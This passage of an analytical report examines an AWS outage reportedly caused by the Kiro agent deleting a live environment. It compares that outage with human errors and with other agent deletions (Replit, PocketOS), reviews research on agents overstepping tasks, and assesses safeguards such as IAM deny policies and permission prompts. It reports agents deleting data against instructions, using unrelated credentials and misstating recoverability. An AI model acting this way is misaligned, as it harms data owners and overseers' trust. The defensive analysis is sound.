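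Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions but did not say which, so the correction can't be used to discount any particular claim in the newspaper's report. CNBC separately supports the deleted reference.

Amazon's post and the draft document conflict less than they appear to. The post covers a few outages within one week, whereas the draft described a trend over several months, so one AI-related incident in that week is compatible with several since the previous summer. Amazon's denial of an approval requirement "for engineers working with AI tools" is also compatible with a rule that every change to 335 systems needs two reviews, since that rule also covers code written by hand. The denial does contradict the reported sign-off rule for junior and mid-level engineers, but nobody has published the rule itself.

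If Amazon is right that AI played a part in only one of these incidents, it was presumably the delivery-time failure of 2 March, for which the internal review named Q. The six-hour outage on 5 March would then not have involved AI tools. Articles that present that outage as a result of AI coding probably have the wrong incident.

The December and March accidents also differ in what the AI did. In March it gave bad advice that a person acted on, whereas in December, according to the newspaper's sources, the agent itself acted. Both accidents involved weak controls around the tool. Amazon concedes that its retail systems let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have, and in December one engineer's session was enough to take down a service for a whole country. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the March failures as a lesson in how companies govern AI. The shared weakness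 supports the complaint about Amazon's rules, but it is little evidence that the adoption target or the layoffs were at fault, because a company with no target can also have weak controls.

The December outage was therefore not Amazon's only incident involving an AI tool, even excluding the earlier one with Amazon Q Developer. It is harder to judge how unusual it was, because a handful of incidents at a company of Amazon's size could be a trend or bad luck, and the staff who first called it a trend have not published their figures.

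### Unchecked AI work at other companies

If engineers everywhere fail to check what AI tools do, Amazon's incentives explain less about the outage. SonarSource surveyed 1,100 developers and published the results in January 2026. TechTarget reports that 96 percent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it to the project's shared record of changes. SonarSource sells a tool that scans code for faults, so it profits if companies worry about unchecked code.

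It is also easy to read too much into the figures. The 52 percent who don't always check include people who nearly always do, and someone might reasonably skip the check on a throwaway script. The survey covered code, while the December outage involved a command on a live system. The survey does show that developers at companies with very different policies can distrust a tool and still accept its work without checking it.

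James Andersen, the Moor Insights & Strategy analyst, told TechTarget that some of his clients, though not AWS specifically, complain of "lazy engineering", in which developers give the AI too much latitude because they are under pressure to deliver faster. An anonymous Amazon engineer similarly told Nolan that people come to rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". Both remarks fit the senior AWS employee's account of engineers who let the AI work without intervention. But pressure to deliver is common across the industry, so Amazon might have had the same problem even without an adoption target.

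### From company policy to one deletion

A policy that affects thousands of people can raise the number of accidents without having caused a particular one. If a courier firm pays its drivers by the parcel, they will probably hurry and crash more often. To learn why one van hit a wall, an investigator would still need to know whether that driver was hurrying, and might find that the brakes had failed.

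Most of Amazon's software engineers used Kiro, under the same memo and in the same climate of layoffs, but the public knows of only one AWS outage involving Kiro. Nobody has reported that the engineer used Kiro to satisfy a manager, was covering for a colleague who had lost their job, or would have preferred another tool. The engineer may simply have found Kiro useful. More than 1,000 Amazon employees have signed a letter demanding a more responsible rollout of AI, according to AECJ's *AI Open Letter*. That shows widespread unease inside the company, but it isn't evidence of what happened in one team in December.

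Rosner-Uddin's report ties the missing approval step directly to the outage. The omission is an organisational failing, because only the company can forbid engineers to act alone. There is therefore decent evidence that Amazon's rules were at fault. The argument about incentives offers a plausible mechanism but has little evidence to support it.

Amazon could test whether its incentives led to more harmful changes, because it keeps records of incidents and its retail division already tracks how much each team uses AI. The critics would have a strong case if the teams that adopted AI fastest also had more harmful changes per thousand, after allowing for the difficulty of their work. Comparing the months before and after the Kiro memo would also help. For the December outage, Amazon could ask the engineer why the repair went to an agent, and the answer may already be in the internal postmortem.

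### How far Amazon relies on agents in late 2026

Amazon has since changed how it describes its engineers' jobs. In October 2026, Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, announced a revised guideline under which the outcome matters more than which tools an engineer used. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, describes the change as putting results for customers ahead of how much AI engineers use. If managers follow the guideline, engineers have less reason to give an agent a task just to have the AI use recorded. Amazon has not linked the revision to any outage, and complaints about inflated usage would have been enough reason to make it.

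Amazon's reliance on agents has grown. On 11 November 2026, it released AWS Emulator, a program that imitates AWS services on a developer's own machine so that they can test software without using the real cloud. According to *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026), thousands of agents wrote all of the code and the team reviewed none of it. Goldberg, a senior principal engineer at Amazon, began with a short request for Kiro to write tests, adjust them until they passed against the real AWS, and then build an imitation that passed the same tests. A usable copy of one AWS service, which passes messages between programs, took 15 minutes.

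Goldberg says he has sworn at the agents more often than he would like to admit, but he attributes their mistakes to "a lack of competence", not disobedience. He therefore built guardrails, which he compares to the outlines in a colouring book, to keep the agents within a well-defined task.

Dropping human review is easier to defend for an emulator than for Cost Explorer. A mistake in the emulator may give a developer a misleading test result, but developers can check the emulator against the real AWS. An agent repairing a live service has no reference copy to check its work against, and customers notice its mistakes at once.

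## Would a person with the same access have done the same?

As Amazon says, a person with the engineer's role could also have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show how likely a person was to do it. AWS has had much larger outages that did not involve AI agents, which supports Amazon's argument. But AWS warns customers that the same permissions are riskier when an agent has them, and agents from other companies deleted live data before and after December 2025.

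### AWS outages without an AI agent

On 28 February 2017, engineers at S3, AWS's storage service, were investigating why its billing system was running slowly. An authorised engineer, following an established procedure, ran a command to remove a few servers that the billing process used. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer entered one of the inputs incorrectly, and the command removed more servers than intended. Some of them supported the index that records the location of every object stored in the Region. AWS had to fully restart the index and a second system, which it had not done in its larger Regions for years.

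S3 worked normally again at 1:54 p.m., four hours and 17 minutes after the command. The outage caused problems for thousands of websites and apps, according to CBS News' *Amazon Web Services outage causes widespread internet problems*. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update the status of individual services on its public status page, because the program for editing that page relied on S3.

In Amazon's best example, an engineer with legitimate access set out to make a small repair to a billing system and caused a much larger outage than the Cost Explorer one. The engineer's judgement didn't prevent this, because the engineer didn't know the command was wrong.

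The outage of October 2025 began with a fault in ordinary automation. Programs find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, through DNS, the internet's directory of names and network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program writes plans for DynamoDB's directory entries, and three copies of a second program apply them independently. On 19 October, one copy checked that its plan was the newest, but then ran so slowly that the plan was out of date when it was applied, and it overwrote a newer one. Another copy was clearing out old plans and deleted the old plan that had just gone live. This left DynamoDB's entry for northern Virginia empty, and engineers had to repair it by hand.

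DynamoDB recovered in under three hours, but the failure spread to the systems that start new servers and distribute traffic, and the whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Some callers to companies using Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. The clean-up program that deleted something in use did not involve a language model.

The July 2026 error was closer to Cost Explorer. From the evening of 16 July until the morning of 18 July, Pacific time, AWS showed customers around the world wrong estimates of their bills. *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026) describes a customer who had spent $0.19 the month before and received an estimate of nearly $2.5 billion. AWS told customers that a configuration change had stopped updates to the unit-conversion data it uses to calculate charges (notice quoted in The Stack, 2026). An alarm detected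 the anomaly within eight minutes but did not stop the calculations or alert an engineer. AWS learned of the problem from customers about four and a half hours later. The error did not affect customers' actual bills.

Neither Dina nor The Stack reports that AI played a part in the July error, and iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* also attributes the error to an update of the billing estimate engine. These reports don't establish how AWS prepared the update. Most of Amazon's software engineers were using Kiro by then, so the July error is weaker evidence of what goes wrong without AI than the 2017 outage, which happened before such agents existed.

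The S3 engineer didn't mean to remove those servers, and nobody at AWS planned to empty a directory entry or multiply customers' bills. But if the Financial Times's sources are right, Kiro planned to delete the environment. The comparable human mistake would be an engineer deciding to fix the fault in Cost Explorer by rebuilding the environment. People do make decisions like that, but these three accidents don't show how often.

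AWS also explained the 2017 outage differently. It wrote in its summary that "the tool used allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly", and didn't use the phrase "user error".

### Human judgement as a safeguard

AWS published a blog post on securing AI agents in April 2026, two months after Amazon's replies to the Financial Times. The post warns that an agent with an engineer's credentials works "without that judgment at machine speed", and it names Kiro as one such agent. It adds that developers often let these assistants use their administrator or production roles.

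This doesn't strictly contradict Amazon's "any developer tool" claim, which is about what the faulty role allowed, not what an agent was likely to do with it. But it may be reckless to give an agent permissions that would be tolerable for a careful person.

AWS also warns of attacks in which an outsider slips instructions into something the agent reads or compromises a tool it relies on. Nobody has suggested that the December outage involved an attack. The relevant risk there is misjudging what is in use, which people also do.

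An engineer who has looked after a service for a year usually knows, without checking, which environment is live and who depends on it. An agent has to find this out from names, settings and files during the session, and may not look. An engineer who is new to the team or exhausted has less of this advantage. The agent's speed probably mattered less in December, since a person can also delete a whole environment with a single command.

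The post gives advice but no measurements. AWS also has some interest in stressing the risk because it sells products for controlling agents, although its press office had reason to play the risk down.

### Deletions by other companies' agents

Three accidents have first-hand accounts from the people who lost the data.

| | Replit, July 2025 | DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
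|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Development work during a code freeze | Remove duplicate cloud resources | Routine work in a test environment |
| Access | The live database, from a development session | The owner's AWS account | A token from an unrelated file, valid for the whole hosting account |
| Loss | A database with more than 1,200 records | Servers, network, and a database with two and a half years of coursework | The live database and its backups |
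| Recovery | The user restored the data by hand | AWS restored the database after 24 hours | The hosting company later recovered the data |

Replit sells a service in which an AI agent builds and runs software for the user. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes, but the agent deleted his database anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" in a post that SFist (2025) reproduces. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wrongly told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data. The agent also produced a message saying that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model writes such a message afterwards in answer to a question.

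A human contractor told to change nothing would very rarely delete the client's database, so the Replit case counts against Amazon's argument. However, nobody has reported that Kiro had a similar instruction in December.

The DataTalks.Club case is more favourable to Amazon. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes moving a new website to AWS with Claude Code. He used Terraform, which, like CloudFormation, builds cloud systems from text files. Terraform records everything it has built in a state file, which it uses to work out what to create or delete.

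Claude Code advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate from his existing course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the live platform and began building a second copy. Grigorev noticed, stopped it, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

While the agent was removing them, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it, which restored the old state file. It then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting things one by one. The command deletes everything listed in the state file, which now included the live platform.

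Grigorev saw the plan, thought it logical and let it run. He blames himself. A person working alone might well have typed the same command, and Grigorev had earlier rejected better advice from the agent. But he hadn't noticed the agent unpacking the folder, which replaced the state file. Someone who had replaced that file by hand would have been more likely to realise what `destroy` now covered. When a person and an agent divide a job, it can happen that neither has all the relevant information. Something similar may have happened in December if the engineer thought the role was harmless and Kiro had no information suggesting otherwise.

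PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, says that an agent in the code editor Cursor ran into mismatched login details in a test environment. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. To do so, it searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it gave full control of the account. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

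Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, prints the same deletion request, so the customer and the hosting company agree on what the agent sent. PocketOS first used a three-month-old copy, and its customers had no bookings on record for people who arrived to collect cars. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the missing data.

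A hurried engineer might also have wrongly guessed that deleting a test volume couldn't affect the live one. Using an unrelated token to delete the test volume is less common, and Crane says the agent's instructions forbade destructive operations.

Railway's explanation, quoted by Tom's Hardware, gives a better reason to think the tool mattered. At the time, deletions made through Railway's website took effect after 48 hours, while those made through its programming interface took effect immediately. A person with the same access who made the same mistake on the website would have had two days to cancel the deletion, so it would have done no lasting harm. Railway has since added the delay to the programming interface as well.

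### How often agents exceed their task

Several research groups have tried to measure how often agents do things nobody asked for. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and recorded any action that went beyond them. The study made roughly 7,500 runs across 500 scenarios, four agent products and six language models.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, summarises results in which agents that continue without asking, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, took unrequested actions substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks first. The rate therefore depends on the program around the model as well as on the model itself.

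When the study also removed the statement of what the agent was authorised to do from the request, Claude Code's rate of unrequested action rose from 0.0 to 17.1 percent. The review suggests that the agent was responding to the wording and not working out the limits of the task for itself. A kinder explanation is that the agent needed the information in the statement, and a new employee without it might overstep too. Under either explanation, the engineer's request to Kiro matters, but Amazon has not published it.

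*Coding Agents Are Guessing* tested work closer to what happened in December, such as rolling back a release or revoking someone's access. Its instructions left out which operation to perform, what to perform it on, or how far to go. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agents overstepped far more often than they completed the task safely. The researchers deliberately made the instructions vague, so the result describes how agents behave under bad conditions rather than in normal work.

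Most overstepping is also mild. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5 percent of runs on file tasks and left unrequested test or draft scripts behind in up to 79 percent of runs on system tasks. These are the highest rates for any combination tested, and a leftover script is much less serious than an outage. The three destructive file operations in InfraBench amount to about 0.6 percent of trials, if each occurred in a separate trial. That rate is a better guide to how often an agent might delete something important, though three events are too few for a reliable estimate.

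A useful measure has to distinguish between leaving clutter and deleting things. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) grades each session by severity. In one example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. The agent fixes it but also deletes tests that were already failing and changes settings that the whole team shares. The grade is worse because the agent crossed an explicit limit and didn't mention the deletion. The example also notes that no data systems were affected. By that standard, deleting a live billing service would presumably rank near the top of the severity scale.

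These studies show that agents overstep and that vague requests make this more likely. But engineers also reformat files nobody asked them to touch and delete failing tests. Without results from people doing the same tasks, we can't tell whether a rate of 17 percent is much worse than human behaviour or about the same.

### Newer models

AI companies were already working on this problem when Cost Explorer went down. OpenAI's (2025) report on GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, was published on 18 December 2025 and has a section on avoiding "data-destructive actions". Its February 2026 report on GPT-5.3-Codex lists the same risk and describes safety training to reduce it. Scores for avoiding such actions rose from 66 to 76 percent over successive Codex models before rising further.

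This is real progress, but it can't be applied directly to Kiro, which runs on Anthropic's models. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data used Claude Opus 4.6, which was released after the outage and was, as Crane stresses, Anthropic's flagship at the time. So newer models had not eliminated such accidents by April 2026. Far more capable models have appeared since, but Amazon has not published a test comparing the December 2025 version of Kiro with today's on the same repairs.

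Even a clear improvement might not reduce the number of accidents. If a new model makes half as many destructive mistakes per task and companies give it ten times as many tasks, the total rises fivefold.

### Why accidents don't give a rate

Calculating how often agents delete live systems requires the number of deletions and the number of times an agent could have caused one. Suppose that 20 such accidents become public in a year. The rate would be one in 10,000 if agents made 200,000 changes to live systems that year, and one in 10 million if they made 200 million. Neither Amazon nor its competitors publish the number of changes, so the known cases are compatible with either rate.

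The count of accidents is also unreliable, because accidents caused by agents probably become public more often than equally bad ones caused by people. An engineer who wipes a database by hand usually tells only the people who have to help. A reader jokingly made the same point under Grigorev's post, asking whether he would also have written about it if he had run a catastrophic deletion command himself.

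Other events are never counted. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, two agents deleted tables from production databases, but the company didn't record the deletions as security incidents because they were authorised and did no harm. A company could learn a lot from near misses like these about how agents choose their targets, but it will lose track of them if it logs only damage.

The people who use agents also differ from those who don't. Grigorev was working on his own late in the evening, and Crane runs a small business. Someone who lets an agent work on a live system may be less cautious about backups and permissions in general. If companies that use agents had more deletions, part of the difference could be due to the people rather than the agents.

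### The comparison that would answer the question

Comparing Amazon's records of changes made with and without an agent would require a great many changes, because serious mistakes are rare. If people caused serious damage in one change out of 10,000 and agents in two out of 10,000, Amazon would need about 235,000 changes of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many comparable changes, but Amazon probably does.

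A re-enactment would give more direct evidence about the December outage. Amazon could build an isolated copy of the Cost Explorer environment with the original fault and access role. It would give the same request to Kiro a hundred times, using the model from December, and to engineers who normally maintain such services. The engineers would have to believe the system was live, because people take more risks with a copy. A third group should review and approve Kiro's proposals, since that may be closer to how the engineer was working in December.

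Suppose Kiro deleted the environment in 30 of 100 attempts (30 percent), and 3 of 30 engineers (10 percent) did the same. If the engineers' deletions happened in circumstances where Kiro would also have deleted the environment, a person would have avoided about two-thirds of Kiro's deletions, and so probably would not have done the same in December. If the two rates were about equal, Amazon's word "coincidence" would be reasonable.

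Even if none of the thirty engineers deleted anything, the true rate among engineers could still be as high as about 10 percent. That result would distinguish them from an agent that chose deletion a third of the time, but not from one that chose it once in twenty attempts.

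## Which safeguards would have stopped the deletion?

Amazon and its critics disagree about what caused the outage, and their explanations suggest different remedies. Narrower permissions should help if the role had too much access, and someone should check the agent's commands if it made a bad decision. Even without settling the cause, it is possible to ask whether a given safeguard would have blocked the deletion.

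### What Amazon says it changed

Amazon says it introduced "numerous safeguards" after the outage. Its public post names only mandatory peer review for production access, and The Decoder also reports staff training. Amazon presumably corrected the role too, since it blames the role for the outage, but the post doesn't mention a correction.

Amazon also doesn't specify whether the review rule covers people, agents or both, as The Stack noted. If only people need a review, an engineer could get a colleague's approval for access and then start Kiro, which would work under that approval. Amazon is just as vague about whether the training covers setting up roles, which would address its own explanation, or supervising agents, which would address the critics' explanation.

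Steve Tarcza, a director at Amazon Stores, has described a stricter rule in which a human must approve "every mutating step" by an AI, according to *Amazon's Internal Probe*, a post on the blog of the software company SoftwareSeni. A mutating step is one that changes something, and Tarcza's examples extend to publishing a document. But Tarcza works in the retail business, so the rule may not apply at AWS, and the approving human could be the engineer running the agent. In March 2026, the press reported that senior engineers had to sign off junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes, but Amazon disputed those reports (Tech Brew, 2026).

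### A prompt that stays on in production

The mildest safeguard is a confirmation prompt that engineers can't turn off while they work on a live system. If the engineer had trusted the command in advance or was running Kiro without prompts, a compulsory prompt would have shown them the deletion before it ran. It would have changed nothing if the engineer was shown a prompt and approved the deletion.

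Kiro's newer permission files come close to offering this safeguard. In current versions, users write rules in a file called `permissions.yaml`. According to Kiro's documentation of November 2026, each rule names a kind of action, such as running shell commands, and can include a pattern that the command must match. The rule then has one of four effects:

- **Deny** blocks the action.
- **Ask** makes Kiro prompt the user.
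- **Allow** lets the action go ahead silently.
- **Evaluate** leaves the decision to a model.

A rule that denies shell commands matching `aws cloudformation delete-stack *`, for example, would block the usual command for deleting a CloudFormation stack.

Users can keep one set of rules for all their projects and another for a single project. Companies on an enterprise plan can add their own rules, which can only block a command or require approval. If several rules match a command, Kiro applies the most restrictive one, so engineers can't override their company's restrictions. Kiro also blocks the agent from writing to its own permission files.

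According to Kiro's migration guide, one rule now covers every tool that performs the same kind of operation, so engineers no longer have to remember to restrict each tool separately.

These files still don't guarantee an approval prompt for actions in production. The rules match command text, file paths or tool names, so Kiro can't tell from them whether a stack serves customers. The documentation is also unclear about whether a company's "ask" rule survives trust-all, the setting that removes approval prompts. Under the stated order of priority, it should. But the same page describes trust-all as trusting every action that the rules "do not deny", which suggests that only denials survive. A company that wants to be certain would need to use a denial.

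### Approval by habit

A permission prompt is useful only if the person reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so that rate isn't alarming in itself. Many people avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them turned off.

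Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without running it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

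The testers were in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so an engineer repairing a live AWS service would probably be more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to publish unflattering figures about prompts, since it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, the fall from 17 to 5 percent is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. Five in six testers missed the dangerous command even early in the session, before they had much time to tire.

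In the same experiment, the automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, so about one in nine still got through. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Kiro's "Approve for me" option works on a similar principle to the automated check, but Kiro's documentation gives no success rate for it.

A compulsory prompt might have stopped the December deletion, but it would not be a reliable safeguard. It would be more likely to work if it named what customers would lose and appeared only for deletions in production. Engineers would then see it rarely and have less opportunity to get used to it.

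### A narrower role for the agent

AWS advises companies to give agents their own roles, with fewer permissions than the people they work for, and to consider first whether read-only access would be enough. With a read-only role, Kiro could have read the logs and settings, found the fault in Cost Explorer and written a repair plan. If the plan was to delete and recreate the environment, AWS would have refused Kiro's request, and the engineer would have had to delete it personally or choose another repair.

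This depends on engineers giving the agent the right role. Someone in a hurry can let it use their own, as seems to have happened in December. AWS therefore recommends permission boundaries, which are policies that a security team attaches to a role to limit what the role can do. AWS carries out a request only if both the role and the boundary allow it. If the role allows deletion by mistake and the boundary doesn't, the deletion fails.

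A permissions boundary would have directly addressed the fault Amazon describes, because it still works if somebody misconfigures the role. But a boundary on the engineer's own role restricts the engineer as much as the agent, so it works best on a role that only agents use.

AWS warns that developers give agents new permissions as they add tools and often don't remove the old ones, so an agent that started with read-only access may eventually be able to delete things. This could explain how the December role became too broad. AWS recommends reviewing agents' roles every quarter.

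In December 2026, AWS previewed separate identities for agents, which should make their roles easier to manage. According to the Taiwanese news article *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), AWS checks the environment in which a program is running and then issues the program its own credentials, which expire after at most 12 hours. The preview has built-in support for agents on certain AWS hosting services, but it is unclear whether it would cover Kiro on an engineer's laptop.

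Giving an agent its own identity does not by itself narrow its permissions. KBY Technologies points out that an agent running under a broad role can still do everything the role allows. AWS says it aims to give each agent "no more access than the person it's working for". Kiro seems to have met that standard in December, since it had the engineer's access, but that access was too broad.

### An explicit refusal

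AWS policies can forbid actions as well as permit them. The following policy blocks three kinds of deletion for anything labelled as production. AWS would reject the policy unless the explanatory comments after the double slashes are removed.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",         // version of the policy language
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "RefuseProductionDeletion",  // a name for this rule
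    "Effect": "Deny",              // refuse the actions below
    "Action": [
      "cloudformation:DeleteStack",   // delete a group of resources
      "ec2:TerminateInstances",       // delete servers
      "rds:DeleteDBInstance"          // delete a managed database
    ],
    "Resource": "*",               // applies to any resource...
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {            // ...that has this exact label
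        "aws:ResourceTag/environment": "production"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

Suppose an engineer's role wrongly allows every CloudFormation action, and Kiro uses it to request the deletion of a live stack. AWS checks all the policies that apply to the request. The role allows the deletion, but this policy denies it, and a single denial blocks the request no matter how many policies allow it. *How Amazon enforcement code logic evaluates requests to allow or deny access*, from AWS's guide for the Chinese Regions, states, "An explicit deny overrides an explicit allow."

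AWS also refuses anything that no policy permits, so a correctly narrow role would produce the same error. But if a colleague later adds too many permissions to the role, that protection is lost, while an explicit refusal still applies. The refusal is safest in an account-wide policy that the team can't edit, because anyone who can rewrite the role could also remove a refusal written into it.

The policy blocks only three actions, so an agent could do similar damage with another, such as overwriting a database's contents. It also relies on labels. According to AWS's reference guide, this condition works only for resources that support permissions based on labels, and the values are case-sensitive. The refusal therefore wouldn't apply to a stack labelled `Production` with a capital P, or to a live stack with no label, and a broad role could delete either. Amazon has not described how it organises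 the accounts behind Cost Explorer, so its own version of this rule might look different.

Greenlight, a newer AWS service, is meant to make rules for agents easier to write. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the preview that opened on 1 December 2026. Companies define limits for their agents, and the service turns them into fixed rules and uses mathematical proof to verify that the agents will stay within them. KBY Technologies cautions that a reliably enforced rule can still be the wrong rule. A ban on deleting production environments would not protect a live environment that the company's records listed as a test copy.

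### Separate rules for the agent and the engineer

Blocking deletions for everyone also stops engineers from making legitimate ones. AWS now offers a way to block an agent's requests while still allowing those made by the person whose credentials it uses. This method depends on MCP servers, programs that give AI agents access to tools and data through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol.

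AWS previewed four MCP servers that it runs itself at its re:Invent conference in December 2025. One of them can carry out more than 15,000 different AWS operations. When an agent's request passes through one of these servers, the server adds two marks before forwarding it, as AWS explains in a blog post:

- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` has the value "true" if the request came through any of the managed servers.
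- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the name of the particular server.

*Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* (AWS News, 2026) describes the marks as a recent addition. The post is dated 2 March 2026, more than two months after the outage.

To use them, a company could replace the condition in the policy above with one that checks whether `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. If Kiro then tried to delete a stack through a managed server, AWS would refuse. The engineer could still delete the stack by hand under the same role, because that request wouldn't carry the mark. AWS states that the marks cover only requests through its managed servers, so companies still need narrow roles.

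AWS's guide for the Chinese Regions also lists both marks, but that doesn't establish that the managed servers are available there or that Kiro used one in December.

### Protection on the resource itself

If Kiro was deleting a CloudFormation stack in December, termination protection would have blocked a simple deletion command even though the role permitted it.

But a role with permission to delete a stack may also have permission to remove its protection. A person who runs into the protection is likely to stop and ask why it is there, while an agent that receives the error message could propose turning the protection off and trying again. The PocketOS agent similarly looked for a way around an obstacle instead of stopping.

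Deletion protection is much stronger if the agent's role can't change it. It is still worth having without that restriction, because turning it off takes a separate command. If Kiro's prompts were on, the engineer would have had to approve both steps, and a request to disable protection on a live system is more alarming than a request to run a repair script.

### A second person's approval

Peer review would have helped only if Kiro had stopped before the deletion and waited for a colleague to read the plan. Even then, the colleague might have approved the plan if the team often repaired the tool that way.

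Kyler Middleton told TechTarget that engineers should generally not run commands in production, which would be a stricter safeguard. Under such a rule, an engineer or an agent could edit the template that describes the live system. A colleague would review the written change before an automated system with its own role applied it. Neither the engineer nor Kiro would hold credentials that could delete the environment.

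People may also read plans more carefully than single commands. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of its permission prompts. This suggests that users don't approve plans automatically. It doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous plan, because they may reject plans when they prefer a different approach.

### The five safeguards in each scenario

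The table applies each safeguard, assuming Amazon had set it up correctly, to the three ways the deletion could have got past Kiro's prompts. This is analysis rather than a finding, because nobody has disclosed which of the three occurred.

| Safeguard | The engineer approved the deletion | Someone had already trusted the command or tool | Kiro was running without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory prompt in production | No | Only if the engineer read the prompt and refused | Only if the engineer refused, or nobody was there to approve |
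| Agent role that can't delete production resources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explicit refusal of deletion in production | Yes, if it covered the action and the resource | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Deletion protection on the resource | Probably, since removing it would have needed another approval | Perhaps, but Kiro might have removed it without asking | Perhaps, but Kiro might have removed it without asking |
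| Peer review | Probably, if the colleague saw the command | Only if Kiro had to stop for the colleague | Only if Kiro had to stop for the colleague |

The narrower role and the explicit refusal work in every scenario because AWS checks each request the same way, whatever happened between Kiro and the engineer. This supports Amazon's decision to focus on permissions. But peer review, the one safeguard Amazon names in its post, is among the less certain to work, unless the rule makes an agent wait for a colleague's review before each destructive step.

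The assumption that a safeguard is set up correctly matters most for the role, because Amazon already had roles that were supposed to limit its engineers, and one of them was wrong. Another carefully designed role could have the same kind of mistake. A refusal or a boundary that a different team maintains would add a second safeguard, and both it and the role would have to fail for the deletion to go through, which is less likely than the role failing alone.

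### What the safeguards cost

Peer review takes engineers' time. If a team makes 40 changes to production a week and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take ten hours, about a quarter of one engineer's working week. That time increases if agents produce more changes than people did. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that the volume of AI-generated code may overwhelm testers, who will then turn to AI to help with testing. He expects more outages as a result.

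Approval prompts slow agents down. Wheatley writes that many users think waiting for human approval defeats the purpose of automation. Anthropic reports that business customers who switched to its automated check completed about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Keen users may have switched first, so the check may account for only part of that difference.

Refusals and narrow roles take less time from day to day, but they also block deletions that are the right repair. Companies therefore need an emergency role that is exempt from the refusal. If engineers start using that role for ordinary work because it is convenient, the same kind of unwanted deletion becomes possible again.

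Slower repairs also do more harm in some services than in others. The DynamoDB failure in October 2025 spread to other AWS services, so requiring engineers to wait for a reviewer could have done real harm. Cost Explorer only reports on spending, so even if it was already faulty when the engineer turned to Kiro, its customers could have waited an hour for a colleague to read the plan.
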